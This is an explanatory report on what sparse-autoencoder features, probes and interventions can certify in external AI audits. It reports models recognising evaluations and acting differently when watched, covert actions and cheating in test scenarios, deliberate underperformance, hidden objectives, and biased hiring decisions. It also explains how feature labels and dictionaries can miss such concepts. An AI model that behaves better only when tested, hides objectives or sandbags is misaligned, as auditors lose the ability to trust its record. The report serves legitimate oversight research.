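# What Interpretability Evidence Can Certify in External Audits of AI Models

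## What auditors are asked to certify, and how a model's internals are broken into features

In an external audit of an AI model, a party independent of the developer assesses the model against stated claims or rules. Certifying a model means stating, on evidence that another party can check, that it has a defined property within a defined scope. Auditors of language models typically give the model inputs, record the outputs and look for patterns. Interpretability research offers a different kind of evidence by studying the computation between input and output. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can label.

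Suppose a regulator asks a developer whether its new model has a hidden objective, meaning an unintended goal that the model pursues without revealing it. The developer replies with a file listing several thousand features found inside the model, each with a short label such as "legal citation" or "apology". The developer points out that very few labels mention deception, and that the features with those labels stayed inactive throughout its tests. An auditor has to decide what, if anything, the file proves. The answer depends on what the regulator wants certified and how the developer obtained the list.

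### Four kinds of claim

An audit is independent, unlike a company's own checks. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's examination of its own system, because conflicts of interest can compromise the information an audit produces. Diakopoulos also notes that auditors may examine the model itself, the product built on it or how an organisation governs it. A hidden objective is a property of the model itself, and claims about the model fall into four kinds that need different evidence.

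The easiest claim to establish is that a model has a capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, because one documented success is enough. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, since the tester may have used a poor prompt or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

An auditor needs a sample to support a claim that an error rate is below some bound. If the auditor draws 3,000 medical questions at random from a defined pool and the model answers none of them dangerously, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers on that pool is below about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to that pool, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way in the audit as in ordinary use.

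Auditors may also be asked to certify causal claims, that a given factor drives a decision. For example, a banking regulator may want to know whether a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode. The auditor can change the postcode, keep the rest of the application the same and see whether the decision changes. This test shows whether the postcode matters, but not what it stands for in the model, which might be income or ethnicity. To test a causal claim about something inside the model, the auditor has to change that internal quantity and observe the effect.

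Finally, an absence claim states that the model lacks something under all conditions in scope. The regulator's question about a hidden objective calls for this kind of claim. No finite number of clean tests can prove it, because a single counterexample under an untested condition would refute it.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They judge behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for bounding bias or robustness, but insufficient for showing the absence of hidden objectives or deception. They reviewed 21 governance instruments and found that such texts increasingly concern absence. They call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the structure of the evidence does not support the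 step from evidence to claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. They consider interpretability evidence from inside the model necessary but not yet sufficient to support claims of absence.

### Why a clean test record cannot establish absence

A model with a hidden objective could behave exactly like a model without one whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, the two models produce identical records, however carefully anyone designs the tests. This is the core of Seth and Sankarapu's case. A clean record is then equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden objective, so neither that record nor more tests of the same sort should change an auditor's odds between the two possibilities.

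Real models recognise tests imperfectly, and the force of the argument depends on how imperfectly. Suppose that Model B recognises a share q of all tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in half of the tests it fails to recognise. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a slip is then

(1 − (1 − q)/2)ⁿ

If q is 90%, the chance of a clean record over 100 tests is about 0.6%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a model like this. If q is 99.9%, the chance rises to about 95%, and the same record is almost no evidence. It would be weaker still if the objective rarely showed itself even in unrecognised tests. An auditor who relies on behaviour therefore needs some estimate of q, which the behaviour itself may not provide.

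Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines it as the capability to distinguish testing from deployment and to adapt behaviour accordingly. The evidence for recognition and for adaptation is uneven in quality.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties on which oversight depends are weakening. In 96% of rounds in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. The 96% is not an estimate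 of q, because a model that considers the possibility of a test has not concluded that it is in one, and may raise the same suspicion during real use.

Whether models act on the suspicion is harder to establish. In the cleanest experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, from a smaller experiment that its author describes as very tentative. The experiment used a task built to tempt models into cheating, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while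 that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's objective shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Auditors therefore can't simply assume that models behave better when tested, and both good and bad results are hard to interpret if they depend on the model's guess about the test's purpose.

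Reading a model's written reasoning gives an auditor only a partial estimate of how often it recognizes a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5% in the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, against 0.8% in its written reasoning. Models can also do more than before without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six.

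For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its automated audits. In 43% of them, the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair and applies to internal evidence in general, because an auditor can use a reading from inside the model only if someone has established what it means. Taking such readings also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

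### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its output to the list it receives instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's list separately. The individual units of the MLP are called neurons.

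Early researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but this was difficult because single neurons often respond to several different things, a property called polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and finds that attention heads are no easier to interpret.

The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are active on any one token, a model can give each concept its own direction, and the small overlaps cause little interference. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and many concept directions have some component along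 that axis, so the neuron responds to all of those concepts.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues regard it as unclear whether the idea is fundamentally right or only useful in practice. It also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions, with the length along a direction giving the concept's intensity. Some concepts are represented this way, but the stronger claim that all of them are is false for at least some models. Even a long list of directions in the developer's file may therefore omit a property that the model stores in some other form.

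### How a sparse autoencoder produces the list

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Here, h is an activation of d numbers, and m is the dictionary size, which is usually much larger than d. The description below follows *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, but splits the encoder into two steps for clarity.

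The encoder first gives every dictionary entry a score, using a learned matrix W and a learned offset c:

s = Wh + c

A sparsity rule then turns the m scores into m strengths, z, most of them zero. The TopK rule keeps a fixed number K of the highest scores and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets any score below it to zero. An older method adds an L1 penalty on the total strength to the training loss and has no hard cut-off.

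The decoder rebuilds the activation from the surviving entries. Its matrix D holds one direction per entry, and b is another learned offset:

ĥ = b + Dz

What the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The left-hand term is the squared length of the error. Ω(z) measures how much of the dictionary the SAE is using, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes using more. The TopK rule enforces sparsity directly, so the basic loss can omit the penalty.

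A feature is one entry in the trained dictionary, consisting of a direction and the inputs on which it is active. People or another model then label the feature by examining those inputs. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few entries and has no term for meaning or honesty. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction is a separate matter from recovering the model's actual structure.

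In a toy example, the activation has three numbers, h = (1.6, 1.3, 1.0), and there are five dictionary entries. To keep the arithmetic short, both offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, although trained SAEs usually learn the two sets separately. The sparsity rule is TopK with K = 2.

| Entry | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.0 |
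| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.02 | 0 |

Each score is the dot product of an entry's direction and the activation; for entry 1 it is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.0. The decoder adds 2.0 times entry 1 to 1.0 times entry 3 to get ĥ = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The error, e = (0.4, −0.3, 0), has a squared length of 0.25, so the SAE has missed about 5% of the activation's squared length of 5.25.

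That 5% is exactly 0.5 times entry 2. If entry 2 were labeled "this is a test", the developer's file would show that feature as inactive on this token because the sparsity rule switched it off, even though the activation contains it and the dictionary has an entry for it. The first number of the activation illustrates polysemanticity. Its value of 1.6 is the sum of 1.2 from entry 1 and 0.4 from entry 2, and anyone reading that number alone could not separate them.

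Other sparsity rules can give different lists. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.6 for every entry reproduces the result above, while a threshold of 0.4 keeps entry 2 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. Under an L1 penalty, where Ω(z) is the sum of the strengths, the result depends on λ. At λ = 0.2, the strengths that minimise the loss are 1.9, 0.4 and 0.9 for the first three entries and zero for the rest. At λ = 1, they are 1.5, 0 and 0.5, so entry 2 is dropped again. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero strengths, which is a known drawback of L1 and one reason researchers developed the newer rules.

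In real models the error is substantial. Its effect can be measured by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which GPT-4, run this way with a dictionary of 16 million entries, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. In the much smaller GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on task-specific data and by 40% with SAEs trained on general text. These figures come from older models and older SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error's direction and size can be predicted from the activation with a simple linear formula. This is more troubling for an auditor, because it means the error is not random noise and may contain structure that the SAE systematically misses.

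### Transcoders, probes, circuits and interventions

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computed that state or how it uses it. Researchers have other tools for those questions.

A **transcoder** has the same two-part design as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of a component, such as an MLP, from that component's input, again using a few active entries of a large dictionary. This makes it a readable substitute for one step of the model's computation.

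A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict one labelled property, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that someone already thought to look for. It also detects correlation, so it may succeed by using information that the model never uses.

A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. To find one, they choose a task, treat the model as a network of nodes and edges, and test which nodes and edges matter for the task. The nodes may be attention heads and MLPs or, in more recent work, SAE features.

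An **intervention** is a deliberate change to an internal quantity, for example the removal of a feature, to see whether the output changes. It is the usual way to move from correlation to cause, and how the researcher makes the change affects what the result can show. If z′ stands for the edited strengths, the careful version changes only the chosen feature and leaves the reconstruction error in place:

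h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

In the toy case, removing entry 1 this way turns (1.6, 1.3, 1.0) into (0.4, −0.3, 1.0). A cruder method feeds the model the edited reconstruction, (0, 0, 1.0), which removes the unlabelled error along with entry 1. If the model's output changes, the auditor cannot tell whether the loss of entry 1 or the loss of the error caused it.

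## From a labelled feature to a claim about the model

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which job applicants to interview, and an auditor finds that a feature labelled "applicant's gender" is active on many of the CVs. The conclusion that the model takes gender into account rests on several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The feature must be active on those CVs, which anyone with the model, the SAE and the text can confirm. The label must be right, meaning that the feature responds to signs of gender and not, for example, to first names in general. The model must use this information, so that some decisions would change without it. It must do so in ordinary operation, not only after a researcher has altered its activations. Claims of absence rely on the label differently. A developer who cites an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that the model was not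 deceptive assumes that deception would have activated the feature.

### How features get their labels

A large SAE has too many features to label by hand, so developers automate the work. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program runs a large body of text through the model and collects passages in which the feature is active, usually the ones where it is strongest. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description, which serves as the feature's label. Another language model, the judge, then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

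Researchers score the predictions in several ways. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use detection, in which the judge picks out the passages that activate the feature, or fuzzing, in which it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a random true example above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

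A label can get a high score even when the feature misses most of the passages the label describes. Suppose that one passage in a thousand contains a harmful request, and that a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only a fifth of those and on no other passages. A tester draws 50 passages on which the feature is active and 50 at random from the rest. The chance that at least one of the 50 inactive passages contains a harmful request is only about 4%, so in about 96% of such tests, a judge who applies the label correctly gets a perfect score, although the feature misses 80% of harmful requests.

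### How labels fail

Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss inputs of this kind. They did not use the labels, so a poor label could not distort the result. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with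 83% of passages that did activate it.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but this may understate the problem for an auditor because the filters removed some features. They excluded features too rare to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passage. A feature for deceiving an evaluator could easily fail both filters. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

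Sensitivity determines how much an auditor can learn from an inactive feature. Suppose a feature is never active unless its concept is present. If its sensitivity is 0.9, it stays inactive on a tenth of relevant texts, so finding it inactive on a text cuts the odds that the concept is present by a factor of ten. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the same finding cuts the odds by only a fifth. If a developer reports that the "deception" features stayed inactive but doesn't report their sensitivity, the auditor can't tell how much weight to give the finding.

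A feature can also respond to things that its label leaves out. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Another feature, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to the exposure setting on a camera. Other features matched their labels well, including one for coffee that also worked in German and Japanese. These hand-picked examples give no error rate, but they show that suppressing a feature can have effects that would not be expected from its label.

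Even an accurate label may fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. Picking out one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the average label supplied 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among roughly seven features.

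Label scores cannot reveal this problem. A detection score depends only on the label and where the feature is active, so two features with the same label and activity pattern get the same score. McCann proposes a test that compares a feature with its closest neighbours. The judge sees one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only the neighbour, and must use the label to tell which is which. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5.

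The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical audit file. The features come from two models and many layers, and much of the collection concerns a narrow area of grammar. A model may also legitimately represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects automatic labels to collide even more often, but did not measure how often they do. Still, a developer who finds and removes one feature labelled "deception" may leave others with the same label in place.

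In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about whether a good label score shows that the model learned anything. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, while others randomised those too. They trained SAEs on every version, then had a Llama model label and score 100 features from each SAE.

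In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The two sets of scores were further apart in the smallest models. To check the scoring itself, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to near chance.

One possible explanation is that a random network preserves structure already present in its input. If a word produces a similar activation each time it appears, an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will score well. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The researchers do not conclude that SAEs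 find nothing of interest in trained models, but an auditor cannot tell from an average label score alone whether a dictionary contains learned concepts or mostly word detectors. Running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model would provide a baseline.

### From activity to influence

Even a perfect label only describes when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call this kind of interpretation correlational because it does not show what suppressing the feature would change in the model's computation. A model might use an applicant's gender to choose between "he" and "she" in its summary, but not to decide whom to interview.

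*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that an activation represents a property. The first, information, is that the activation correlates with the property well enough for a probe to predict it. The second, use, is that the model performs worse at its task when a researcher removes the information. The third, misrepresentation, is that inserting the information into an activation that lacks it makes the model more likely to treat the input as having the property. To test the third condition in the hiring example, a researcher would take the gender signal from one CV, insert it while the model reads another, and see whether the model mistakes the applicant's gender.

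An intervention needs a control, because almost any change to an activation has some effect on the output. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to pick out features that should promote a coherent group of output tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". They then set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most strongly. As a control, they separately zeroed another feature that was active at the same position with a similar magnitude, but whose weights did not point to such a group. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the chosen feature had a larger effect on the model's score for the token most closely associated with that feature. The median change in score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

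This is good evidence that the chosen features influence particular words. However, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models studied met the selection criteria, and the experiment tested each feature on the texts where it was most active. Influencing the next word is also very different from influencing a decision such as whom to interview.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. Makelov and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with an activation of three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in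 output comes entirely from the third.

Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the difference between A and B. To test this, the researcher copies A's component along v into B:

h′ = h_B + (v · (h_A − h_B)) v

The dot product is 2/√2 = √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1, 0), so h′ = (1, 1, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, matching A. But the third number, which is the one that matters in normal operation, is still 0, so the intervention only appears to confirm the researcher's belief. The output changed because the edit moved part of a difference that the model ignores into the second number, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Copying the numbers one at a time exposes the mistake, because only the third raises the output from 0 to 1.

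The example shows that this error can occur, but it does not show how common it is. The opposite error is possible too. If a model carries the same information by two routes, blocking one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both. Large edits can also push an activation into a state that the model never reaches by itself, where the model's response may reveal little about its usual behaviour.

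Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes two research groups that studied how a model performed the same mathematical task. Both groups' explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. An auditor who checks only whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs could accept either one.

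### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), a study of hiring, shows what a well-supported causal claim can look like. Karvonen and Marks first tested behaviour by giving language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and asking whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

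In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked well. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when limited to yes-or-no answers. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

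When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. This held even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

Karvonen and Marks did not use an SAE to correct the bias. Since they already knew which concepts they were looking for, they computed a direction for each one from a separate set of synthetic examples. For race, they averaged the model's activations over examples with Black people and over examples with White people, then subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model read a CV, they changed every activation v at every layer as follows:

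v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, then b is 2, and the edit sets every activation to 2 along that direction, so the two groups no longer differ there. The researchers did the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because the cruder edit of setting the component to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to near zero in all four open models tested with Meta's details, including Mistral. Across all tests, the remaining bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The side effects were mostly small. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the average interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

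The researchers also tested a less direct cue by removing the names and adding membership of a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black colleges and two predominantly White institutions of broadly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit sharply reduced this gap too. This is useful evidence that the directions represent race, because they came from different texts with different signals of race. It is not conclusive because, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, a college can also signal prestige or region.

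An auditor could use these results to support two claims. The first is that the edited model's racial gap stays below a stated bound in the tested scenarios. The measured interview rates support this directly, whatever the directions represent. The second is that information along these directions contributes to the original model's biased decisions. The before-and-after comparison supports this, and the small side effects make it less likely that the edit simply disrupted the model. Repeating the edit with random directions would test that possibility more directly.

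Because the edit acts on every layer at once, it does not show where or how the model combines race with the hiring decision. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and its scenarios typically lacked detailed job descriptions. The researchers could apply the edit only to open models, because it requires access to a model's activations.

### Which test supports which claim

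The hiring edit would be just as useful if its directions represented something that merely correlates with race, such as perceived social background. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate usefulness, which is whether a feature helps with a stated task, from three other questions about SAE features. Recoverability is whether the SAE finds the structure that is really there, meaning is whether a feature's description makes accurate and specific predictions, and faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations the original model uses. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to another.

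Recoverability is the hardest to establish for a real model. Researchers can measure it directly with synthetic data because they know which concepts generated the data, but there is no agreed list of a language model's concepts to check against.

The table below applies these distinctions to claims that might appear in an audit. Each test is a minimum requirement, and passing it supports the claim only for the model and conditions tested. For the claim about inactive features in the last row, the auditor also has to consider what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

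| Claim | Question | Minimum test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE finds the concepts that the model stores | Recoverability | Recovery of known concepts from synthetic data, and tests of meaning on the real model | The same procedure on a randomised copy of the model |
| This feature responds to X | Meaning | Predictions on unseen texts with and without X, including near misses | Similar features, and newly written examples of X |
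| This feature helps to predict X | Usefulness | Accuracy on data not used to choose or train the predictor | A linear probe on the original activations, trained with the same labelled examples |
| Changing this feature changes the decision | Influence, a step towards faithfulness | Removal of the feature with the reconstruction error left in place | Removal of an unrelated feature of similar magnitude |
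| The model normally uses X to decide | Faithfulness | The intervention above, and changes to X in the input that affect the decision through this feature | Separate tests of each part of the edit, and of other routes to the same output |
| Removing X makes decisions fairer | Usefulness | Outcomes before and after, under realistic conditions | A simpler method such as prompting, indirect cues to X, and tests of other abilities |
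| X was absent because its feature was inactive | Meaning and recoverability | The feature's sensitivity on texts known to contain X, under the audit's conditions | A probe for X on the reconstruction error |

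## How dictionary size, random seed and training choices change the features found

Suppose a regulator gives the same model to two auditors, and each trains an SAE on the same layer. One uses a dictionary of 16,000 features and the other a dictionary of a million. They also use different random seeds and different training text. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations well and their labels score well, but the first auditor finds a feature labelled "deceiving an evaluator" and the second does not. This can happen without either auditor making a mistake, because the features an SAE learns depend on these choices as well as on the model.

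### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the auditor finds all the split features, but an auditor who removes only one of the eleven San Francisco features may underestimate how much the model relies on the concept.

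Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One feature in a Gemma SAE seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed inactive on the word "short", and a feature for that word was active instead. The information was still in the model, since the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read the first letter from the activation. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

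The sparsity penalty favors this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is p + c. A dictionary with separate entries for p and c needs two active features, each at strength 1. A dictionary that replaces c with the combined direction (p + c)/√2 needs only one, at strength √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer features and has a lower L1 penalty. The feature for p must then stay inactive on "short", or the SAE would count that direction twice.

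Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features per token, and adjusting these settings reduced it but did not eliminate it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only clear cases, in which a single other feature replaces the expected one.

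Spelling is a narrow test, but many other concepts also have specific cases that fall under a general one. Every falsified test report is a case of deception, so a dictionary with a feature for falsified reports may also have a general "deception" feature that is inactive on those reports. Absorption may therefore be one reason why Tian and colleagues found well-labelled features that failed to activate on many relevant inputs, and why average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

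### What a dictionary leaves out

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sufficiently large SAE would find a model's true features, as some researchers had hoped, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

The researchers tested completeness by stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If the error grows, the combined SAE now represents the same thing twice, and the new feature should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical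 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 Small, adding features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error.

The researchers compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The larger SAE's increase serves as a control, since inputs that activate the feature might be harder for both SAEs to reconstruct. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error therefore came partly from concepts it had missed entirely.

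Anthropic's 2024 work had already shown that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE, which had 34 million features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The chance was 50% for concepts that appeared slightly less than once every N tokens, where N is the number of live features (those that are ever active). Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's features were live. On this pattern, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

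A developer's statement that "no such feature was found" therefore mainly covers concepts common enough for a dictionary of that size to include. Hiding an objective from an auditor is an uncommon topic in ordinary text, so it may not have its own feature. The model may still represent such a concept, and the SAE may capture it through a combination of other features. In Anthropic's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. An auditor who searched the feature labels for the city's name would miss it.

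A larger dictionary can add rare concepts, but it can also replace general features with more specific ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but it leaves no feature for "blue". Similarly, an auditor examining a hiring model might find features for female nurses and female engineers but none for women in general.

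Leask and colleagues tested whether real features are combinations like this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilt the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304, using an average of four for each. An "Einstein" feature broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

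This is good evidence that many features are not atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is partial. The parts may not be atomic either, because they come from another SAE whose size somebody chose. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is reasonable for research. In an audit, though, whoever chooses the size also influences which concepts can appear in the evidence.

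### The effect of the random seed

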